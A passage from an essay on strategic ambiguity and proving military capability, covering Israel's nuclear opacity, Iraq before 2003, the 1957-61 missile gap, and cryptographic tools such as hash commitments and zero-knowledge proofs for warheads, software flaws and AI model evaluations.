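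A hypothetical example shows how doubt can substitute for weapons. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the big power's leader is a dove, 20 percent that he is a hawk and 60 percent that he is an opportunist. An opportunist would gain between 0 and 30 units from attacking an unarmed state, with every amount equally likely. If the small power is armed, the leader loses an extra 40 units by attacking it and 10 by leaving it alone. A weapons programme succeeds half the time, and the chance that the small power's leader is crazy is tiny.

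If the small power has to reveal what it has, it always tries to arm. It then faces a 20 percent risk of attack if it succeeds and an 80 percent risk if it fails.

If it refuses inspections, the big power can't tell whether it is armed, so having weapons no longer changes the risk of attack. They only help the small power if it has to fight. Arming is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of attack is at least

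*κ* = *k* / (*σγ*),

where *k* is the cost of the programme, *σ* is its chance of success and *γ* is the benefit of having the weapons in a war. If *κ* is 70 percent, the small power tries to arm one time in three, so it has weapons one time in six. This is enough to deter opportunists who would gain less than 5 units, and the risk of attack settles at 70 percent.

Doubt thus cuts the chance that the small state is armed from one-half to one-sixth, and its risk of attack if unarmed from 80 to 70 percent. But if it is armed, its risk rises from 20 to 70 percent, because some opportunists attack who would have stayed away if they had seen its weapons. In this example, the big power benefits more reliably from the ambiguity than the small one does. With the same numbers, the effect depends on *κ* as follows.

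| Risk of attack at which arming pays (*κ*) | Effect of refusing inspections |
|---|---|
| Below 50 percent | None on arming, because the small power always tries to arm |
| 50 to 68 percent | The small power arms less often, but some opportunists would still prefer inspections |
| 68 to 80 percent | The small power arms less often, and every kind of big-power leader prefers the ambiguity |
| Above 80 percent | None on arming, because the small power wouldn't arm even if it had to reveal everything |

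Ambiguity can therefore replace weapons when they are expensive, but not so expensive that the state would do without them anyway. The big power can sometimes help by assuring the small one that it has no plans to attack. But hawks have a reason to say the same, because they would rather attack an unarmed state. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the small power ignores the reassurance and arms.

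Israel did build nuclear weapons, so its ambiguity wasn't a substitute for having them. Baliga and Sjöström mention a simpler motive for its silence, since an open declaration might have brought sanctions or started a regional arms race.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had no such weapons in Saddam Hussein's last years in power, but many governments thought it did. After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the regime secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991. Because no inspectors were present, it later struggled to prove the weapons were gone.

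In 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the invasion, reported that Iraq had no significant stockpiles. His report concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions and keep the ability to rebuild his weapons later, and that he was reluctant to look defenceless in front of Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. According to a 2006 account quoted by Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

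Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers a different explanation. Because Iraq had lied about its past programmes, each new admission gave other governments another reason to keep the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials, who went on acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully with the inspectors. Much of what looked like a deliberate bluff may therefore have come from confusion and fear inside the regime.

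The 1995 order is hard to reconcile with a steady policy of bluffing, but both explanations could be partly right. Saddam might have wanted to worry Iran and also failed to convince Washington when he tried. It is unclear whether doubt ever deterred Iran, which had its own reasons not to start another war.

Iraq's difficulty was that two rivals had the same doubt. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with one rival that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be building up its strength. Ambiguity can be the state's best choice, depending partly on how hawkish the rivals are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq seems to have misjudged the second rival, the United States, which invaded in March 2003.

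Scholars disagree about whether doubt about Iraq's weapons was the main cause of the invasion. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the other thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. An article on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, takes the first view, arguing that Washington invaded mainly to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power. Even if the second school is right, the doubt gave the administration its public case for war.

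Washington believed that both Israel and Iraq had dangerous weapons or were close to getting them, but treated the two very differently. Israel was a friendly state that had promised restraint, and by 1969 American officials thought they were probably too late to stop it. Iraq was an enemy whose promises Washington didn't trust, and defeating it before it had a nuclear bomb seemed possible. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state partway through a weapons programme may be more exposed to attack than one that has finished.

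### What Israel's silence leaves out

Israel is not a real exception, because the rivals it may have deterred knew about its nuclear weapons. Nasser and Sadat knew, and so did the governments that later fired missiles at Israel. Any deterrent effect came from their belief that the weapons existed, which didn't depend on an official declaration.

The silence limits what Israel can do with the weapons. Israel can't openly demand something in return for not using an arsenal it doesn't admit to having, so opacity suits deterrence much better than compellence. It also can't say exactly which acts would lead it to use the weapons, so its enemies have to guess. Sadat seems to have guessed, correctly, that crossing the Suez Canal would not.

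## Bluffing and being exposed: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Unlike Israel, which kept quiet about weapons it had, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s about missiles he mostly didn't have. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. By 1961 the United States was actually ahead in ICBMs.

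### How Khrushchev suggested a force he didn't have

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and on October 4 it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a warhead to America. Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM, but it didn't show how many they had built.

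Foreigners could track a Soviet test launch, but they couldn't count the missiles a factory produced. Khrushchev filled in the rest with public claims. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, recounts that he claimed in August 1957 to have ICBMs that could reach "any part of the globe", and that Moscow claimed in November 1958 to have begun serial production. He also boasted that his country was making missiles like sausages.

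Soviet secrecy made such claims hard to check. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the former CIA officer Gene Poteat recalled that the agency had no case officers in the Soviet Union at the time. The historian Timothy Naftali described how the Soviets had tricked foreign attachés at a 1955 air show by flying the same bombers past repeatedly in a wide loop, so that the attachés counted them as new ones. Khrushchev may also have known what the Americans believed, because Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American colonel with access to secret estimates of Soviet forces.

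Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, treat the boasts as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West for political gain. They distinguish what Soviet leaders threatened to do from what they could have done. Khrushchev most wanted a settlement in Germany. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. If they refused, he would give East Germany control of their routes into the city. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), when he first announced his plans for Berlin that month, he compared himself to a man who goes to church to pray for peace and has bombs thrown at him, but said that "when I come there bomb in hand to ask for peace, they will listen".

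Khrushchev was also trying to protect himself. According to Naftali, he decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumer goods and rely on new missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that in the meantime the Americans would exploit Soviet weakness if they knew about it.

Despite his bluff, Khrushchev made no progress in getting the Western allies to give up their rights in Berlin, according to the CIA study. He let the first deadline pass and set another in June 1961. The allies could believe he had the missiles and still doubt that he would start a nuclear war over the city.

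### What American intelligence expected

The CIA and the other American intelligence agencies jointly assessed Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates. The table shows how many ICBMs they expected the Soviet Union to have in 1961. The 1957 figure comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, who gave it from memory on the JFK Library panel. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figure comes from a popular history by Gresham.

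| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1957 | About 200 |
| 1960 | 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers (Air Force: about 50) |
| Historians' later count | 4 |

The American Prospect (1994) reports that the September estimate counted only four ICBMs, but the estimate's declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers. The historian John Prados said on the panel that the number four never appeared in any American estimate. He added that in early 1957, before Sputnik, the CIA had predicted that the Soviet Union might have one or a few missiles ready in 1961. That prediction was far more accurate than the estimates that followed.

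The later estimates were too high partly because analysts had little direct evidence of Soviet missiles. According to an annex to the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961), figures for Soviet bombers rested mainly on good information about production and military units, while figures for missiles depended much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking. Almost everyone in American intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, which would take hundreds of missiles. So the estimates described the force that analysts thought Moscow wanted. When the CIA began to find far fewer missiles, its analysts were reluctant to believe it, because a small force didn't fit that aim.

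Prados said that the Soviet ICBM programme stopped for more than six months in this period, yet the next estimate didn't reduce the predicted threat.

The Air Force had a further reason to favour high numbers, since a large Soviet force would justify buying more American missiles. Politicians also used the estimates. In early 1960 the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, refused to tell a Senate committee how many ICBMs the latest estimate gave the Soviet Union. Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12, 12 being the American total. According to Prados, the *New York Times* reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap that year.

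President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but couldn't explain why without revealing his best source, a secret spy plane. He also had to consider what would happen if he publicly called Khrushchev a bluffer and turned out to be wrong.

### How the Americans checked

The U-2 spy plane began photographing the Soviet Union from high altitude in 1956. The flights found no large ICBM force, but they covered only part of the country, so anyone who believed in the gap could say the missiles were somewhere else. The flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. That August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a series of photographic satellites that could cover far more territory.

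By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had enough evidence for what they called a "sharp downward revision" of their estimate of Soviet long-range missile forces. The State Department's Office of the Historian published the revised estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

1. The Americans had identified three ICBM bases under construction and a possible fourth. The launch pads resembled one at the Soviet test range that seemed designed for a new, smaller missile.
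2. The new missile wasn't ready. The Soviets had launched new types of rocket 26 times that year, and only about half the launches were generally successful.
3. The new bases therefore probably couldn't fire anything yet. The Soviet Union still depended on its bulky first ICBM, and analysts suspected only one base for it, at Plesetsk, possibly with as few as two launchers.

The upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for finished bases that the Americans might have missed. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBM bases were most likely to be.

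This ruled out a large force but not a small one, as a rough calculation shows. Analysts thought a typical new base had eight launchers, so the 150 ICBMs the CIA had expected would have needed about 19 bases. Suppose each base had an even chance of being in the area the Americans could see. The chance of missing all 19 would be about one in 500,000. But 25 launchers would have needed only about three bases, and the chance of missing all three would be one in eight.

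This assumes that the Soviets hadn't deliberately put their bases where the Americans weren't looking, and that analysts recognised every base they saw. According to the estimate itself, two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places nobody had suspected.

The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe. Khrushchev was therefore not bluffing when he threatened London or Paris. He could also hit American cities with bombers, submarine-launched missiles and a few ICBMs, but he could not disarm the United States in a surprise attack.

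### Which clues were any good

The head of Air Force intelligence disputed the new figure and said the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev wanted people to draw this conclusion. A weak state can also behave boldly, as A could in the running example, so Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin was poor evidence of how many missiles he had.

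Secrecy was also weak evidence that Khrushchev was bluffing. The new bases had anti-aircraft missiles nearby but were still highly vulnerable to attack, so he would have had good reason to hide them even if he had built hundreds. His unkept deadlines suggested a bluff, but a leader who had plenty of missiles and didn't want a war could equally have let them pass.

An ICBM base needed a railway line, support buildings and staff housing, and these were better clues to a real missile force. Plesetsk appeared to have housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people. Kaplan recalled that Air Force officers used to show slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggest that it might contain an ICBM. Nobody could prove that it didn't, but the tower had nothing around it to supply or control a missile. The September estimate concluded that even the simpler bases had taken at least two years to build, so a large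 force could hardly appear between one set of photographs and the next.

Test launches showed which missiles worked, regardless of what Khrushchev claimed. The Soviets could not develop a reliable ICBM without firing it over long distances.

### Gilpatric's speech

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just won the election by warning that the Soviet Union was ahead. The formal estimates did not reflect the American lead until September.

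On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric made the case publicly in a speech to the Business Council in Hot Springs, Virginia. Senior members of the administration helped him prepare it. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he said that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had written parts of it. McNamara worked on it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes, and Kennedy read it beforehand.

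The usual explanation for having Gilpatric, a deputy secretary, give the speech is that the same words from Kennedy or McNamara would have sounded too much like a threat. Gilpatric was still senior enough for Moscow to treat the speech as official policy. Kennedy may also have wanted someone else to announce that the missile gap he had campaigned on didn't exist.

The speech gave figures for American forces only. In the long excerpts that Time printed, Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers, and nuclear delivery vehicles numbering "in the tens of thousands". His central claim was that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use by striking first.

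Gilpatric didn't say how many ICBMs the Soviets had or how the Americans had counted them. He said only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, according to a news report reproduced by Real Time 1960s. This secrecy protected the Corona satellites and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. Gresham says some of Penkovsky's information went into the September estimate.

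Withholding the evidence didn't make the speech less convincing to Khrushchev, who already knew how few ICBMs he had. He only needed to learn that the Americans knew too. Exposing a bluff is much easier than proving one's own strength, because the bluffer can check the accusation against what he already knows.

America's allies had no such way to check, and Gilpatric said reassuring them was part of the plan. The administration wanted them to build up their conventional forces, which made more sense if they weren't facing overwhelming Soviet missile superiority. Weapons and Warfare reports that Washington gave NATO governments briefings with pictures, which were almost certain to also reach Soviet intelligence. Gilpatric went to Europe immediately after the speech and found the speech had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

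### The Soviet replies

Gilpatric's speech came at a bad time for Khrushchev. At the Communist Party congress then under way in Moscow, he had argued openly with the Chinese delegation, which had walked out. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, moved his own speech forward to October 23 to answer Gilpatric and told the delegates, "The threat does not frighten us!"

On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic, the largest nuclear explosion ever. Khrushchev had announced the test on October 17, four days before Gilpatric's speech, so it was not planned as a reply, although it looked like one.

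The bomb was real and easy to detect from abroad, so it was much better evidence than a boast. The explosion showed that Soviet scientists could build enormous bombs, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The bomb weighed more than 20 tons and needed a specially modified bomber to carry it. In September, after the Soviets had talked of a 100-megaton weapon, American intelligence had said that it did not believe they had a missile warhead that powerful or a missile that could carry one to the United States. *Proposed Presidential Statement on Nuclear Testing* (Smith, 1961), a draft circulated two days after the explosion, insisted that the United States had not lost its military lead.

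Gilpatric's speech largely ended Soviet claims of outright military superiority. The CIA study noted in 1964 that Soviet leaders had rarely made such claims since the Americans discovered in 1961 how much Khrushchev had been exaggerating.

### Did exposure calm Berlin or lead to Cuba?

The timing makes it hard to credit Gilpatric's speech with easing the Berlin crisis after 1961. Khrushchev had already withdrawn his deadline for a German settlement on October 17, before Gilpatric spoke. He may already have suspected that the Americans knew the truth, but he also had another reason to relax. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, which stopped its citizens from fleeing to the West. The speech also didn't prevent a confrontation six days later, when Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall.

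Naftali thinks the speech made things worse. Soviet records show that Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now use their military strength to extract concessions, as he had tried to do. He decided to put pressure on the United States around the world rather than back off until his new missiles were ready. Naftali thinks this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

The CIA's 1964 study supports part of this argument. It concluded that putting missiles in Cuba appealed to Khrushchev mainly because of their effect on the balance of power. Forty launchers there would have increased the Soviet missile force able to hit the United States by more than 60 percent, and much sooner than he could have built the same number of ICBMs at home. He also hoped to use them to get his way over Berlin. According to the study, American officials were still publicly confident of their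 superiority in early 1962, and this confirmed his belief that he needed the missiles.

But the speech didn't create the imbalance. Khrushchev already knew he was behind, and he would have fallen further behind even if Gilpatric had said nothing. He also wanted to protect Cuba, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. The study warned that almost every question about Soviet motives allowed at least two answers. Gilpatric told WGBH that he hadn't seen the Cuban missiles as a major strategic move, though he thought they would greatly complicate matters in Berlin and NATO.

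The study also suggests that after the speech Khrushchev had no reason to think the Americans overestimated Soviet strength, but that he still doubted their resolve, which a threat also requires. He had watched Kennedy hold back American forces at the Bay of Pigs, when Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Castro in April 1961, and then accept the Berlin Wall, so he expected the United States to accept the missiles in Cuba too.

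The running example shows why a bluffer might respond to exposure by building the weapon it pretended to have. As long as B wrongly believes that A has the secret weapon, B will concede up to 85 units, so building the weapon would gain A nothing more in bargaining. Once B discovers the bluff, it will concede at most 55. A weapon that B could see would raise that limit back to 85, so it is now worth up to 30 units to A in bargaining.

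Khrushchev's bluffing had also made it harder for the Soviets to catch up because, Naftali argues, it encouraged the Americans to build more missiles. The Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman ICBMs, and Gilpatric and McNamara eventually recommended 1,000. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many when the Soviets had so few. Naftali says the reason was political, because nobody wanted to risk falling behind if the Soviets later began a major programme.

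Kennedy could have told Khrushchev privately that he knew about the bluff. He and his brother Robert, the attorney general, had a secret channel to the Soviet leader, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it for this. A private message would have spared Khrushchev a humiliation in front of the Chinese and his own party. But it wouldn't have reassured the NATO allies, and Khrushchev would still have been just as far behind in missiles.

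## Proving a capability without disclosing it

Gilpatric could expose Khrushchev's bluff without presenting evidence, but a state that wants to prove its own strength needs some, and evidence good enough to convince a rival may also help the rival respond. Cryptography offers two ways to supply evidence while holding back the details. A hash commitment proves that someone had a particular file by a particular date. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

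### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file with the same string, so the string can serve as the file's fingerprint.

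1. State A writes down what it has and adds a long random number to the file.
2. A publishes the file's hash.
3. Later, A publishes the file itself, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the earlier string.

If the strings match, state A had the file when it published the hash and hasn't changed it since. The random number prevents state B from guessing the file's contents. If the file said only "yes" or "no", state B could hash both words and see which one matched.

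A hash could also help a saboteur prove that it caused a failure. A target may mistake sabotage for an accident, as with North Korea's missiles. A could publish the hash of a note predicting that B's next missile test will fail, and reveal the note after the failure. But B should ask how many other hashes A has published. If 5 percent of tests fail anyway and A secretly predicts failure for 20 tests, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one prediction will come true by luck. A can then reveal that note and keep the others secret.

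### The Mythos Preview hashes

On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), so most people couldn't test the claim.

Anthropic's researchers reported thousands of serious software flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published 15 hashes of reports and exploits (working methods of attack). For a flaw in software that separates customers sharing a cloud computer, for example, they gave a hash beginning b63304b2 and didn't name the product.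 They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

The hashes proved very little when they were published. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A company with no such model could have published 15 hashes just as easily, so until the files are released, the hashes are no more convincing than an announcement. They do make a bluff easier to expose later, because everyone can see whether the files appear on time.

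The better evidence in April came from flaws that developers had already fixed. The researchers described a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also had the model write attacks on Linux flaws patched more than a year earlier. These examples showed the model's skill without revealing an unpatched flaw.

Anthropic later began listing hashes in a public ledger. As of May 22, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, according to its figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had listed 7,349 hashes and reported 5,087 flaws, and it knew of 629 that maintainers had patched (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent as real.

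Anyone can check an opened entry by downloading the underlying file and hashing it, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The ledger keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings, which makes it harder to hide failures by deleting them. Its dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outsider can rely on a date only if someone they trust saw the hash by then.

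A ledger is also useful only to the extent that its owner is willing to open the entries. Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that, nearly three weeks after the launch, details were available for only 27 fixed flaws, and ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day limit. He also noted that some patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, so other people may have found those flaws first. A hash can show that its publisher knew about a flaw, but it can't rule out that others knew too.

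### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A hash convinces people only once its owner gives up the secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them while the owner keeps it. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s. Such a proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
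- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is which. Ben holds one ball in each hand and shows them to her. He then puts his hands behind his back, decides at random whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Anna has to say whether he swapped them.

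If the colours differ, Anna is right every time, but if they are the same, she can only guess and is right half the time. A cheat passes *n* rounds with probability 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

Ben doesn't learn which ball is red, because Anna tells him only whether he swapped them, which he already knew. He could have written out a perfect record of the game without her. Roughly, cryptographers call a proof zero knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything he sees by himself.

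Ben's record won't convince anyone else, because he could have made it up. So if A proves its capability to B in this way when making a private threat, B can tell a third state what happened but can't pass on the proof.

To make a claim publicly, A can use a version of the proof that anyone can check. This version replaces Ben's random choices with a hash of the proof so far, so A can produce it alone. But a cheat can then keep trying in private until one attempt succeeds, which would take roughly a thousand attempts for a ten-round proof. Designers therefore make the chance of success on each attempt far smaller.

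### Proving that a warhead is real

Inspectors who oversee the dismantling of nuclear weapons have to confirm that each one is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them see the design. Earlier proposals relied on an electronic "information barrier", a device that removes the secret details from a measurement before the inspector sees it. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could use such a device to steal secret data, and the owner could rig it to pass a harmless object. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection systems more complicated and harder to certify.

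An alternative is to never record the secret data. In a game that illustrates this, Anna has two cups of 40 marbles each and wants to prove to Ben that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She secretly puts 60 marbles into each of two buckets. Ben chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If one cup had held only 30, Anna would have needed 70 in the bucket it was emptied into, and she would have had to guess which one Ben would choose.

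The warhead protocol uses neutrons instead of marbles. Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the main steps in a presentation at Los Alamos.

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead. Inspectors might pick it at random from a deployed missile.
2. The owner secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead blocks most neutrons, the owner loads a high count, and where it lets many through, a low one.
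3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test.
4. They send a beam of neutrons through each object. If the two match, the neutrons that get through fill in the negative, and every detector ends up with about the same total.
5. They repeat the test with freshly loaded detectors.

An owner who substitutes a fake warhead has to load a different negative into one set of detectors and hope that the inspector uses that set on the fake. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles, so they need no electronics that either side would have to trust.

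Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out the full proposal in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It relied on computer simulations, which suggested that the method could detect an item with some of its material removed, while an honest owner would reveal nothing. With a fake, the final image is no longer flat and shows where the item differs from a genuine one.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method on real objects, using metal cubes in place of warheads. They could tell whether two objects matched without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

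Inspections of this kind would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which a state refuses an arms agreement because inspectors would see too much. But the test shows only that an item matches the reference, so if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. The method is also poorly suited to revealing a new secret weapon, because B has never accepted any example of it as real.

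### Proving knowledge of a software flaw

Part of this difficulty does not arise with software, because A and B can hold identical copies of a program. A might want to prove that it knows an input that makes the program write outside its own memory, a common kind of security flaw.

To do so, A turns the program's run into a list of equations that hold only if the computer carried out every step correctly. Another equation holds only if the forbidden write took place. A commits to its secret input and all the intermediate values, then proves in zero knowledge that they satisfy the equations. B learns that A knows such an input, but not what it is. Cryptographers have made proofs like this for real programs, using flaws that were already public, such as the Heartbleed bug in the encryption software OpenSSL.

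The method works best when a flaw has an unmistakable symptom. According to Carlini and colleagues, existing tools reliably separate real memory errors from false alarms, and all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported to Firefox were genuine. A flaw in the logic of a login page has no such symptom, because the program runs exactly as written. A and B would first have to agree on what the page was supposed to do, and a statement precise enough to prove might show B where the mistake is.

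Even a perfect proof reveals which program B should search. If the program runs B's air defences, B also learns that A has a copy. A could instead prove that at least one of 100 named programs has a flaw, but B would then have less reason to fear for any particular one. Anthropic's ledger avoids this leak by showing only a hash and a date until the company has notified the maintainer, and it names the project even later. In the meantime, the entry proves nothing about the flaw.

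### Proving what an AI model can do

An AI developer could use similar methods to prove that its model scored 90 percent on a test without releasing the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Someone else then chooses the questions, so that the developer can't train the model on the answers.
3. The model answers, and the developer proves that each answer came from the committed weights.
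4. Anyone can mark the answers and work out the score.

Current systems prove single replies or parts of them, so a whole test would need many proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes three of the systems in the table. The time for the earliest, zkLLM, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last row comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

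| System | Model | Time to prove | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one sampled proof | Designed to, but not yet fully proved |

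The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. For example, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the first token after a passage, which would be enough for a multiple-choice question but not for an essay.

A government could easily afford such proofs. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 answers of that length would cost about $64 and take one graphics processor about 26 hours. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle for Sable, because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* also gives up some secrecy for speed. It takes milliseconds to record a run and to check a proof, but the proof includes some of the weights.

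Most of these systems prove claims about a whole-number version of the model rather than the version its developer normally runs. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but AI models usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can change slightly with the order of the steps. On one set of texts, Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

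Song objects that customers want to know about the model that served them. That objection matters less for proving a capability, because if the whole-number version scores 90 percent, the developer has a model that can score 90 percent, whatever it normally runs. Song's own system checks ordinary arithmetic by sampling parts of the computation, but at its default settings a developer could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Such a check may catch a company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, but a rival government would probably want a stricter test.

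Luck is another problem, because a model that chooses its words partly at random might answer correctly on the tenth try. Sable derives the random choices from a number that the client supplies, so the developer can't secretly rerun a question until the model gets it right. Models that use outside tools, as they would in a realistic hacking test, are harder to cover because Song's system doesn't prove that what the tools return is true.

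Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 131 seconds of proving work for a model with 13 billion weights, but the challenge was only 512 tokens long, whereas developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

### What B would concede to a proof

In the running example, a perfect proof that A would win 80 percent of the time would get A 85 units without helping B develop a countermeasure. But nobody can write that claim as a set of equations, so A can prove only something narrower, for example that it knows how to make B's air defence software fail.

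In the earlier cyberattack example, B gave the whole attack a 15 percent chance of working, partly because it thought A had only a 60 percent chance of making the network fail once inside. If the proof makes B certain of that step, the chance rises to 25 percent, and B will concede 62.5 units instead of 59.5. The proof can't show that A would get into the network, keep it down, or be willing to attack. B may also now find and fix the flaw, in which case A would have been better off saying nothing.

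A single proof also doesn't show how many flaws A has found, but hashes can help with that. A could publish hashes of 50 flaw reports and let B choose five for A to reveal. If only 25 of the reports were genuine, the chance that all five would be genuine is about 2.5 percent. A discloses five flaws to convince B that most of the rest are genuine. B would also have to check that the reports described different flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered several of its published totals, partly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

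B also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Solberg notes that a computer has verified the mathematics behind FlashProve, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it. A mistake in those programs could lead B to accept a false proof. The risk is greatest when A claims to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws, because A might find one in the checking program. Mythos Preview found flaws in widely used cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker bypass certificate checks. B would therefore want its own experts to write the checking program, just as the garrison in Syria sent its own engineers into the tunnel.

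## Why an AI lead is hard for a rival to verify

A cryptographic proof can show how a model did on an agreed test. But to coerce a rival with a lead in AI, a state has to convince the rival that the state's models are better, that the difference would matter in a war, and that the lead won't disappear before then.

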